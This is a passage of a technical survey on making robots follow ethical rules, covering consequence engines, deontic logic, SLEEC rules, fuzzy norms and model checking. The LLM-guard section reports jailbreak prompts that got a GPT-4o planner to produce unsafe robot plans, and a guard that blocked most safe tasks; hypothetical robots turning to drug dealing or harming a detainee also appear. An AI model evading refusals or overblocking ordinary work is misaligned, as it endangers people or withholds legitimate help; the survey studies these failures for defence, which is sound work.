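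Even the successes were partly luck. The scoring gave A no reason to prefer H or H2, but the robots' starting positions and times were never exactly the same, so one of them sometimes appeared to be in danger first and A went after it. In other runs A dithered. Winfield explains that the engine started afresh every half second and could reverse its choice each time, and describes a run in which A could easily have reached H2 but let both fall in. The engine's simulation treated H as moving in a perfectly straight line, which it didn't, and repeating the simulation corrected the error as A got closer.

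A rule for breaking ties would have stopped the dithering. The researchers deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. That is a fair point about which person to save, but a less convincing reason to save neither. Tossing a coin and sticking to the result would probably have rescued more robots without favouring any of them.

The set-up made A's task easier in other ways. Overhead cameras supplied everyone's position, the simulator ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi, and A's map of the arena was fixed in advance. A's obstacle avoidance ran on the robot itself, without waiting for the engine, so some movements bypassed the ethical check.

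Vanderelst and Winfield later built a version with NAO humanoids, in which the stand-in human could give the robot spoken orders. This system couldn't simulate everything the robot might do, so the controller proposed a few options for the ethical layer to judge. Dennis and Fisher pointed out that the controller must already have been using ethical considerations to pick those options, so some of the ethical reasoning happened outside the layer. Even a proof that the layer always chooses the best option it is given would not show that a rescue is among those options.

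### Underneath every other program

Both the governor and the consequence engine are additions to a robot that can run without them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) argue against this approach in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*. They want every robot operating system to include an "ethical substrate" above the sensors and actuators and below all the decision-making software. The substrate would have to approve every action and, ideally, every software change.

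There are two arguments for putting a robot's ethical controls in a separate layer. The first is that if the controls are just another program, somebody who steals a military robot can delete them. The second is that robots acquire new software, which may conflict with the controls. In a hypothetical example, a company buys an empathy module for its care robots from a start-up that knows nothing about ethical controls. One of the robots is looking after a dying man whose six-year-old daughter will almost certainly end up on the streets after his death. After the robot comes across a television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer, the module concludes that making and selling methamphetamine is the right thing to do.

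A simplified version of the story shows how a proof could catch this:

- The empathy module says that the robot must take care of the patient's needs.
- A separate information module has recorded that the patient needs money, and that the robot has no legal way to earn any.
- The robot's general knowledge says that meeting this need means giving the patient money, that giving money requires having it, and that having it requires either selling drugs or doing some legal work.
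- Selling drugs is illegal, and the robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts.

The duty and the need together imply that the robot must give money. It must therefore have money, and to have money it must sell drugs, which is forbidden. Each module passes a check on its own because neither contains the whole chain of reasoning. A theorem prover found the contradiction when Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave it all the statements together. A substrate could then reject the new module or look for the smallest change that makes the statements consistent again.

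This catches a kind of fault that testing the modules separately would miss, but it requires each module to come with a list of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, even if the module is a neural network. The scheme does not guarantee that the list matches what the network does. The argument from theft is also incomplete, because a thief who can replace the operating system can also remove the substrate, unless the hardware runs only approved software.

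Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their own system doesn't meet their requirement. It uses ethical reasoning only when it classifies a situation as ethically charged, so actions in other situations go ahead unexamined. It sensibly saves time by trying fast, shallow checks first, then comparisons with past cases, and full logical reasoning only if those don't settle the matter.

### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

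A more recent design can be added to an existing robot and changed while the robot is working. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine rules for a humanoid that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they can't eat yet. If their glucose is low, it instead gives them an approved snack and tells a nurse. This rule requires the robot to act, so the design can handle a case where doing nothing would be dangerous.

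The software has three main parts. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions, such as "glucose is low". An enforcer runs a formal model of the rules and works out which obligations apply. An executor translates each obligation into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned.

The enforcer produced the expected obligation in all 750 randomly generated test situations. The robot received its obligation 76 milliseconds after the situation changed on average, and 104 at most. Evaluating the rules took less than two milliseconds on average. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed below about 300 milliseconds for up to around 300 clauses. This is quick enough for serving meals, though a person walking at ordinary speed covers about 40 centimetres in 300 milliseconds.

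The perfect score shows that the software applies the rules correctly, but it is less impressive than it looks because the expected answers came from the same definition of the rules that the enforcer follows. The 750 situations were also simulated, on a small wheeled robot. The demonstration on a real humanoid covered only one rule. That prototype ignored the time limits in some rules, such as waking a patient within five minutes or else calling a nurse.

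A more basic difference from Arkin's governor is that the robot's ordinary commands don't pass through the enforcer. The enforcer only monitors for conditions that trigger a rule, so a harmful action that no rule anticipates goes ahead. The robot also has to reach a stable state before it can safely switch to a new task, which could matter in an emergency. De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe physical problems during exercise to the robot's main software.

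### Guards around language-model planners

Many newer robots use a large language model to turn an instruction into a plan. These planners have no explicit rules to verify, and people can manipulate them with carefully worded prompts. Researchers have therefore put a separate guard between the planner and the robot.

The guard that comes closest to a verified layer is RoboGuard, by Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. The robot's designers write a few general rules in English. In the experiments, these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas. A second language model, which never sees the user's instructions, applies the rules to the robot's current map and writes constraints in temporal logic. For example, if a person is in one part of the building, a constraint might forbid the robot from driving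 there. Ordinary software then checks the proposed plan against the constraints step by step. If the plan violates any of them, the guard substitutes behaviour that satisfies them all.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final step always produces a plan that satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposed. They then tested the whole system with 70 harmful requests in three simulated settings. The unguarded planner, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused nearly all of them when the wording was plain. When the researchers used prompts designed to get around its refusals, it produced unsafe plans 92.3% of the time. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, and to 5.2% against an attacker who could see everything inside the guard. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests. (GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current planner might start from a different figure.)

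The theorem also held in the failures. In those cases the second language model had left out a necessary constraint, for instance because it had not treated a hammer as a possible weapon, and the software then enforced an inadequate list. When the researchers stopped this model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the constraints, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The proof covers only the checking, so the robot's safety depends mostly on how well a language model understands the situation and on an accurate map.

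RoboGuard didn't block any of ten safe tasks, but these were an easy test because they involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. *RoboSafe* (2025) used a harder test in a simulated household. Before each action, a vision-language model lists the objects in view, looks up similar past cases and writes a short piece of code to check for danger. The robot may switch on a microwave containing food, for example, but not one containing a fork. A separate check covers sequences of actions. If the robot turns on a stove and doesn't turn it off within a set number of steps, the guard adds the missing action to the plan.

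The researchers compared RoboSafe with four other guards on three planners. ThinkSafe asks a model whether each action is harmful, Poex adds safety rules to the planner's prompt, AgentSpec enforces rules that people have written in a formal language, and GuardAgent comes from work on software agents without bodies. Averaged over the planners, the results were:

| Guard | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
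|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| Poex | 74.9% | 39.1% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| GuardAgent | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe prevented most hazardous tasks, nearly matching RoboSafe, but it also prevented three-quarters of the safe ones (last column), so few people would keep using a household robot that relied on it. AgentSpec's fixed rules rarely interfered with safe tasks, but they missed most of the dangers, because whether an action is dangerous often depends on what else is in the room.

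RoboSafe performed much worse on long tasks in which the danger comes from the order or timing of the steps. Planners without a guard produced a safe plan for 10% of these tasks, and RoboSafe raised that to 37%. No other guard helped much. A demonstration on a real robot arm covered only two hazards, swinging a knife and dropping a block onto a figure lying below, and the guard stopped both. *RoboSafe* also reports that checking adds only about 0.02 seconds per action, though this probably excludes the time the vision-language model takes to write the check.

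*LogicGuard* (2025), which pairs a language-model planner with a critic based on temporal logic, was tested only in simulated environments, including the game Minecraft. RoboSafe's checks are ordinary code, which a computer runs exactly as written, but a model writes new ones for every action, so engineers cannot verify them in advance. AgentSpec's rules missed most of the dangers, but they exist before the robot is switched on and are therefore available to verify in advance.

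## Writing ethical principles as rules a machine can check

The principles "keep away from people" and "do not harm people" are both too vague for a computer to check. No sensor detects harm directly, and "do not harm people" does not specify what a robot should do when every available action is risky.

Suppose a warehouse robot is carrying a tall stack of boxes along an aisle at two metres a second when a worker steps out ahead of it. If it brakes hard, it stops in time, but the boxes fall off near the worker. If it swerves, it keeps the boxes and hits a shelf. Before the robot can apply the principle here, its designers have to do four things:

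1. Name events that the robot can observe. "Worker ahead" might mean that the scanner has detected a person-sized object in the robot's path, less than four metres away.
2. State the condition. One part of "do not harm people" might become "no load ever falls within two metres of a person", or G ¬(drop ∧ near) in temporal logic.
3. State the exceptions. The designers may want to let a light box fall there if the alternative is running the worker over.
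4. Rank the rule against others, such as a rule against damaging shelves.

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) use "proxy" for something measurable that stands in for an abstract principle. In their care-robot example, spoken assent is a proxy for the user's autonomy, and the robot checks for it with voice recognition. Proxies rarely match the principle exactly. For example, a heavy box could land just over two metres from the worker and slide into their legs without violating the rule above.

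Researchers disagree mostly about how to handle exceptions and rankings.

### Comparing violations from the top

An ethical policy is a set of ethical principles ordered by how bad each is to violate. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues wrote one for an unmanned aircraft. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) presents a very simple way to apply such an order, using a short C program. Drechsler and Plump mainly want to use it while an AI system is being trained, but the program would compare a robot's actions in the same way.

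Each property has a priority number. For a candidate action a, vᵢ(a) is 1 if the action violates property i and 0 if it doesn't. The program adds these up separately at each priority level Π:

V_Π(a) = the sum of vᵢ(a) over all properties i with priority Π

The program then compares two actions from the highest level down. At the first level where the totals differ, it ranks the action with fewer violations higher. If the totals never differ, it reports that the two actions are tied under the rules. Designers can also mark a property as hard. An action that violates a hard property ranks below any action that violates no hard property, regardless of their other violations.

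The rules contain no exceptions. In Drechsler and Plump's main example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth violates "protect life" (priority 100) and lying violates "be truthful" (priority 50), so the program ranks lying above telling the truth. It does this without a rule that allows lying to save a life, and the output still records that the lie violated a rule.

For the warehouse, the table below takes its first two properties from Drechsler and Plump and adds a third.

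| Property | Priority | Brake hard | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect life | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid serious harm | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid damage to goods | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The totals first differ at level 90, so the robot swerves. If the boxes contained pillows, braking would no longer violate "avoid serious harm". One action would damage the boxes and the other the shelf, so the totals would be equal and the program would report a tie.

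Drechsler and Plump think that breaking a tie arbitrarily and hiding that it occurred would give a false impression of ethical certainty. They suggest instead asking a person, adding properties, or choosing on non-ethical grounds. The first two take too long for a robot that is two seconds from a collision, so its designers need to choose a default in advance.

A worse problem is that the program counts violated properties rather than injured people. Suppose two people are standing behind the shelf, and swerving would topple it onto them. Swerving now also scores 1 at level 90, so seriously injuring two people ties with seriously injuring one. If the designers anticipated this case, they could add "avoid serious harm to more than one person" at the same level, which would give swerving a total of 2. A yes-or-no property also treats a 5% chance of injury the same as a 95% chance if both exceed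 the designers' threshold.

The priorities only give an order, so 100 is not twice as important as 50, and no amount of damage at level 20 can outweigh one violation at level 90. Drechsler and Plump concede that this may be too rigid. But the comparison is easy to check exhaustively, because their program describes an action by six yes-or-no facts, which gives only 4,096 ordered pairs to compare.

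The same comparison works for sequences of actions if a monitor decides whether each sequence violates a property. Drechsler and Plump express such properties in notation from PSL, a standard language for specifying computer chips. They give a rule that a dangerous action always requires prior authorisation, and another that assistance must follow a detected threat to life within two steps. As printed, the second rule uses the PSL operator next_a, which requires assistance at *every* step of the window, so a robot that helped promptly but stopped before the window ended would fail it. The operator for "at least once" is next_e.

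### Duties that begin when another duty is broken

Deontic logic is used to reason about what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Its basic operator is O, and O p means "it ought to be that p". In the standard version, O p is true if p holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible situation in which all duties are met. An action is forbidden if there is a duty not to do it, and permitted if there isn't. Standard deontic logic assumes that duties never contradict each other, so O p and O ¬p can't both be true.

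Standard deontic logic seems a natural language for a robot's rules, but it has trouble with duties that apply only after another duty has been broken. Roderick Chisholm published the classic example in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others.

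The warehouse rules can have the same structure. Let c mean that the robot keeps two metres from people, and s that it hits the shelf:

1. The robot ought to keep its distance: O c.
2. If it keeps its distance, it ought not to hit the shelf.
3. If it doesn't keep its distance, it ought to swerve into the shelf.
4. It hasn't kept its distance: ¬c.

The second and third sentences each have two possible translations, depending on whether O covers the whole conditional or only its second half. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) gives the results of checking all four combinations for Chisholm's original sentences with the proof checker Isabelle. In warehouse terms, they are:

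| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(c → ¬s) | ¬c → O s | Contradiction |
| O(c → ¬s) | O(¬c → s) | Sentence 3 follows from 1 |
| c → O ¬s | ¬c → O s | Sentence 2 follows from 4 |
| c → O ¬s | O(¬c → s) | Both of these redundancies |

In the first row, the robot keeps its distance and therefore leaves the shelf alone in every ideal world, which gives O ¬s. But the robot has not kept its distance, so sentence 3 gives O s. These two obligations contradict each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a theorem prover could also derive a duty to drop the boxes on the worker.

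In the second row, sentence 3 is true only because no ideal world contains a robot that is too close. For the same reason, O(¬c → ¬s) and "if it doesn't keep its distance, it ought to speed up" are also true. The logic therefore gives no useful instruction when the robot is too close, which is the one situation where it needs one.

*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* rejects all four translations because none captures what the sentences mean. But the translation in the third row may be good enough for a robot that needs an instruction immediately. It gives the right answer, O s, without a contradiction. The redundancy matters more to someone maintaining the rules, because a tool that checked them against this situation would list sentence 2 as unnecessary.

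A common remedy is a conditional obligation, written O(s | ¬c) and read as "s is obligatory given that the robot hasn't kept its distance". One family of systems, due to Lennart Åqvist, ranks possible worlds from better to worse, and a conditional duty describes the best worlds where the condition holds. The ranking is close to a priority order, with worlds where the robot avoids both the worker and the shelf first, worlds where it hits the shelf next, and worlds where it hits the worker last.

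Other conditional systems have had more serious problems. José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed theirs to handle broken duties and revised it several times between 1997 and 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found that the latest version can make a bad option obligatory when a better one is available. The original example concerns exam grades but is easily adapted to the warehouse. The four possible outcomes, from best to worst, are A (the robot stops safely), B (it hits the shelf), C (it drops the boxes near the worker) and D (it hits the worker).

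1. If only A and B are possible, the robot ought to achieve A. If only C and D are possible, it ought to achieve C.
2. In both cases, it therefore ought to achieve "A or C", because adding an impossible alternative changes nothing.
3. A duty that holds in two sets of circumstances also holds in the two combined. So if all four outcomes are possible, the robot ought to achieve "A or C".
4. A duty survives when the options narrow, as long as it is still possible to fulfil. If A becomes impossible, the robot still ought to achieve "A or C", which now means C.

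The axioms imply that the robot must drop the boxes near the worker even though it could have hit the shelf. Each axiom in the derivation looks harmless, and Kjos-Hanssen checked the mathematics in Lean. Another result in the paper is even more damaging to the strongest version of the 1997 system. With finitely many possible worlds, its axioms allow at most one forbidden world and make avoiding it the only real duty, but a robot needs to avoid more than one kind of accident.

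Kjos-Hanssen quotes the legal theorist Jaap Hage's view that deontic logic has two purposes, describing what would be ideal and working out what to do in the real world, and that one logic can hardly serve both. A robot's ethical layer mainly needs to work out what to do. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) avoids Chisholm's puzzle by treating duties as constraints that other considerations can override. Drechsler and Plump's program also avoids it, because a duty the robot has already broken counts equally against every remaining action and so can't affect the choice.

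### What the robot knows and intends

Some ethical principles depend on what an agent believes or intends as well as on what it does. Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute developed the deontic cognitive event calculus to express such principles. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes its main operators. K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows φ at time t, and B, D and I work the same way for belief, desire and intention. O(a, t, φ, ψ) means that a ought at time t to bring about ψ if φ holds. The condition φ is meant to block contradictions like the one in Chisholm's paradox.

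Ordinary first-order logic can't express knowledge safely, because it allows two names for the same thing to be swapped. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of somebody who knows that the owner of a knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the person doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, a prover could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the person did know. In the same way, it could conclude that a robot knows a worker is ahead when the robot knows only that object 17 is ahead.

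*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) states the central inference for a simplified version. If an agent believes φ, and believes that it ought to do ψ when φ holds, it has ψ as a goal. In the warehouse, φ might be "a worker is ahead and the load is loose", and ψ might be "swerve". If the scanner misses the worker, the robot doesn't believe φ, so it doesn't acquire the goal. An investigator with a record of the robot's reasoning could then see that the fault was in perception, not in the rule.

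The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, first replaces each statement about belief, duty or intention with a placeholder, so that a fast standard prover can work on the rest without substituting one name for another inside those statements. If that prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the special rules for belief and duty, adds the results and tries again.

In tests on two versions of the trolley problem, each with 38 or 39 formulas, simulating the events took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds. The remaining checks added about 1.1 seconds for the two versions together. The warehouse robot would travel more than two metres in 1.1 seconds. Computers are faster now, but some of the delay is unavoidable because no procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows in first-order logic. A robot using such a prover therefore needs a time limit and a safe default. The 2017 system also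 could not handle uncertainty, and by 2019 the group had not yet proved that its algorithm was sound (derives only valid conclusions) and complete (derives all of them).

The calculus can describe failures that a simple list of prohibitions would miss. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) presents a demonstration in which a Nao humanoid has one module for self-defence and gets another for guarding detainees. Each module seems fine by itself. Small wheeled robots have knocked the humanoid over before, and when ordered to detain one, it destroys its prisoner despite having derived that it ought not to. In a second run, an ethical layer connected to the operating system prevents this. The slides add categories for acts that go beyond duty, such as a robot diving to save someone when it has no obligation to.

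### Rules with "unless" and a time limit

SLEEC rules, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, are meant to be readable by lawyers, carers and ethicists, who are unlikely to write formulas in a deontic calculus. A rule has the form "when *trigger* then *response*", with an optional time limit and exceptions that begin with "unless". Triggers and responses are events, and their names are capitalized. The conditions in exceptions are measures, which the robot can look up whenever it needs them. If several exceptions apply, the last one takes precedence.

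Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the method with a wheeled robot that has an arm and helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The robot's first rule is "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". The second requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The third requires it to call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, but if the user doesn't assent, it must not call for four minutes.

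The last two rules can conflict, although all three sound sensible. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and a smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The second rule requires a call by the third minute, while the third bans calls until the fourth. (The paper's explanation gives the ban as three minutes, which would still cause a conflict here.) Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which works because it can then never outlast the two-minute deadline. But the robot might still have to wait nearly a minute before reporting a fire, and the checker would accept this delay because it breaks neither rule.

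The third rule contains a more dangerous mistake. It forbids the robot to call for help unless the user assents. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot can't call for the person who needs help most. The repaired rule forbids the call only if the user is responsive and doesn't assent. The robot therefore needs a new ability to check whether the user is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anybody answers.

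Two kinds of tool look for such faults. One translates the rules into tock-CSP, a language that describes a system as a sequence of events, with a special event called "tock" marking each unit of time. A model checker called FDR compares the rules in pairs for conflict and redundancy. In one faulty design, the robot kept fetching ingredients after the user fell, and five tocks passed before the call, which breaks the four-minute rule. FDR's counterexamples are long strings of events that people without technical training find hard to interpret, so *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) adds a language model.

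The other tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole set of rules into a form of first-order logic and looks for five kinds of fault, which *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) defines. Two warehouse rules are enough to illustrate them:

- W1: when WorkerAhead then Brake within 1 second, unless loadLoose then Swerve within 1 second.
- W2: when ShelfAlongside then not Swerve within 5 seconds.

| Fault | Meaning | Warehouse example |
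|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering a rule always leads to a violation | Another rule bans all braking and swerving, so the robot can never obey W1 |
| Situational conflict | Triggering a rule leads to a violation in some situations | The robot passes a shelf, and two seconds later a worker appears while the load is loose |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would allow nothing new | Another rule requires braking within 2 seconds if the load is secure |
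| Over-restriction | The rules prevent something the robot needs to do | Another rule bans all movement while anyone is in the building |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something undesirable | Swerving topples the shelf onto somebody in the next aisle |

A situational conflict counts only if the robot could reach the situation without having broken a rule. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) also requires that nothing the robot does afterwards can prevent a violation. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts before running the other checks, because if two rules conflict whenever a worker appears, any other rule with the same trigger will look redundant.

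The designers could resolve the conflict between W1 and W2 by deleting W2, in which case the robot would hit the shelf, or by adding another exception to W1, "unless shelfAlongside then Brake". A conflict checker would accept either version because both are consistent, but the second protects the shelf by dropping the boxes near the worker. The insufficiency check could catch this, but only if somebody had listed a load falling near a worker as something the robot must avoid.

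Rules can also conflict in real care robots. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a case in which one rule requires the robot to notify a caregiver and another blocks the message to protect the user's privacy. The tool can find the conflict, but the people concerned have to decide which value should take priority.

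*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) uses a simpler method, translating the rules into classical logic. The robot can use the same translation to work out its obligations while running. The enforcement software by De Sanctis and colleagues builds on this, adding minimum delays and an "otherwise" clause for missed deadlines. Their rule about waking a patient within five minutes or else calling a nurse has the same structure as Chisholm's puzzle, since the second duty begins when the first has failed. The rule causes no contradiction because the first duty has expired by then.

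### Degrees of truth

All of these methods need yes-or-no conditions, but many words in ethical rules have no sharp boundary. If "near" means within two metres, a worker 1.99 metres away is near and one 2.01 metres away isn't. Fuzzy logic replaces yes and no with a degree of truth between 0 and 1, so "the worker is near" could be true to degree 0.75.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, apply this to a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot should refuse if the user is undressed, unless they are highly distressed. To measure distress, it classifies the user's age as young, middle-aged or old, and their blood pressure, heart rate and temperature as low, medium or high, each to some degree. Every combination of these has a rule that gives a distress level of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. (The paper mentions 243 possible rules, but that figure includes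 the three possible answers for each of the 81 combinations.) A rule's weight w is the smallest of its four input degrees, and the final score is the weighted average:

D\* = Σ Dᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the worked example, the score is 0.635, which is above the 0.6 cut-off for "highly distressed", so the robot opens the curtains. The final decision therefore depends on a sharp boundary again, as it must whenever the robot has to either act or not act.

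The warehouse robot could use the same formula to decide whether dropping its load would be dangerous enough to justify swerving. Suppose "near" is fully true up to one metre and falls steadily to zero at three metres, and the boxes are heavy to degree 0.6 and light to degree 0.4. Three rules give a danger of 0.8 if the load would land near the worker and is heavy, 0.5 if near and light, and 0.2 if far. At 1.5 metres, the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25, and the score is 0.584. At 1.3 metres, the score is 0.617. With a cut-off of 0.6, the robot brakes in the first case and swerves in the second. For these boxes, the fuzzy rules are equivalent to "swerve if the load would land less than 1.4 metres from the worker", which is as sharp as any other rule, although nobody chose the 1.4-metre threshold or wrote it down.

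This makes proof harder, but a computer can still prove facts about the formula, such as the highest score it can produce. Engineers, however, can no longer predict the robot's behaviour from the individual rules, because averaging can have effects that none of the rules contains. Suppose there are two rules for dry floors and two for wet floors, and both pairs give a heavy load a danger of 0.8 and a light load 0.2. A load that is heavy to degree 0.7 and light to degree 0.3 scores 0.62 on a completely dry floor. On a half-wet floor, each heavy-load rule has a weight of 0.5 and each light-load rule a weight of 0.3, so the score drops to 0.575. The water has moved the score below the cut-off and changed the robot's decision, even though the wet and dry rules are the same.

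Fuzzy logic also makes checking for conflicts less informative. In ordinary logic, "swerve" and "don't swerve" can't both be true, but in fuzzy logic one can be true to degree 0.6 and the other to degree 0.4, without producing a contradiction that would alert the designers. Drechsler and Plump mention a related difficulty with using logical rules to train a neural network, where preserving the crisp meaning of hard properties "remains a challenge".

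Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, show that current methods verify only part of a fuzzy system. Their care robot has to decide what to do when a patient refuses medicine. It uses the severity of the illness and the patient's mental state to estimate the risk, then accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again immediately. Dyoub and Lisi break the robot's six original rules into 12 simpler ones and convert them into a Petri net, a diagram of conditions and the steps that connect them. They then search the net for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. The search treats each condition as either on or off, so it verifies the structure of the rules but not the degrees of truth that make them fuzzy.

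Dyoub and Lisi use degrees of truth only at the validation stage, when they compare the rules with a reference model they discussed with medical experts. The comparison showed that the robot's rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, a serious omission that the structural check could not have found. After adding this factor, they tested two cases in which the experts' answer had to reach a degree of truth above 0.70. One passed with 0.72 and the other failed with 0.64.

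Designers can keep much of the benefit of fuzzy logic without giving up proof if they use it only for measurement. Assadi and Inverardi's final algorithm does this by calculating the distress score, turning it into a yes or a no, and then applying an ordinary if-then-else rule. An engineer can prove that this rule keeps the curtains closed whenever the user is undressed and the score is 0.6 or less. It would take data from patients to answer the medical question of whether a score of 0.6 corresponds to severe distress in a real person.

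## Proving that the ethical layer obeys its rules

A rule such as "keep the curtains closed while the user is undressed, unless they are highly distressed" is easy to verify because it turns two facts into one decision. An ethical layer in a working robot is harder to verify because it receives new information while the robot is still acting on the old, drops plans that fail, and chooses between options that other software proposes. To verify such decisions, researchers often write the layer as a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions.

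These names come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human reasoning, but inside the program they are just stored data. A belief is a statement such as "worker ahead", which may be false. A desire is something the agent is meant to achieve, and an intention is a goal that it is now pursuing, along with the steps that remain. The programmer supplies plans in this form:

trigger : guard ← body

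A plan's trigger is usually a new belief or goal, its guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and its body lists the steps to carry out. In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs from the sensors, selects a plan whose guard is true, and carries out part of it.

### Trying every input

Suppose the warehouse robot has two plans. If it believes that nobody is ahead, it drives on. If it believes that a worker is ahead and the load is secure, it brakes. When neither plan applies, it continues with its current intention. The property to prove is that the robot never intends to drive on while it believes that a worker is ahead:

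G(B worker → ¬I drive)

Here B means "the agent believes" and I means "the agent intends". The model checker doesn't need a simulation of the warehouse. It replaces the sensors with a stand-in environment that can return any combination of inputs, and then works as follows:

1. The agent starts and asks for sensor information. The environment returns one of the four combinations of "worker ahead" and "load loose".
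2. The agent updates its beliefs, selects a plan and acts on it. The checker tests the property in each state along the way.
3. The agent asks for information again, and any of the four combinations may follow.
4. When the agent finishes, or reaches a state that the checker has already examined, the checker returns to the most recent choice of inputs and tries a different one. It stops when the property fails or nothing is left to try.

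The property fails in this case. The environment first reports an empty aisle, so the robot drives on. It then reports a worker and a loose load. Neither plan covers that combination, so the robot keeps driving towards the worker. A tester who put the worker in place before switching the robot on would miss the fault, because the robot wouldn't yet have an intention to continue with. Adding a third plan, to swerve if the load is loose, fixes the program.

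Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe this general method in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013). Because the environment can return anything at any time, the result doesn't depend on how workers behave. But it covers only what the agent chooses given its beliefs, so a robot whose scanner misses the worker can drive on and still satisfy the property. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues accept in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019) that nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, so they aim to show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons".

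The main tool for this work is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which can run an agent's own program through all its possible executions instead of checking a separate description of the program. This avoids mistakes in the description but uses more time and memory, so AJPF can't handle very large numbers of states. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still gives AJPF as its example of how to verify a robot's decisions, and notes that checking them in advance doesn't slow the robot down. It also suggests translating the properties being checked into ordinary language, so that people without a technical background can confirm they are the right ones.

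### An aircraft with nowhere good to land

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, applied the method to an unmanned aircraft with an ethical policy. The policy ranks harming people as the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. These principles are too abstract to use directly, since moving ten metres left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The designers therefore list concrete concerns for each phase of flight and give worse violations higher numbers.

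The aircraft doesn't consult this list in normal flight, because Dennis and colleagues assume that its ordinary plans, which follow the Rules of the Air, are ethical. If the agent has no suitable plan, or has tried one without success, it requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the concerns it might violate. The agent then compares the plans starting with their worst violations, much as Drechsler and Plump's later program does.

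In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. The planner returns three options:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

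The agent rejects the field with people because only that option has a violation of rank 5. The other two tie at rank 4, but the field with power lines also has a violation of rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

The proof concerned another scenario, in which an intruder approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require the aircraft to turn right, but this doesn't work. The planner then offers three plans: a left turn, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2); a return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4); and an emergency landing, which risks violations of ranks 2, 3 and 4. The agent tries them in that order. AJPF let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so the check covered every way the plans could succeed or fail.

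Dennis and colleagues proved one property for each concern. For hitting something on the ground, it was:

G(B concern(ground) → B others_violate(ground, aircraft))

One property is that if the chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, then every plan the agent hasn't yet tried risks hitting either something on the ground or another aircraft. Together, the four properties mean that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as bad. AJPF explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds per property.

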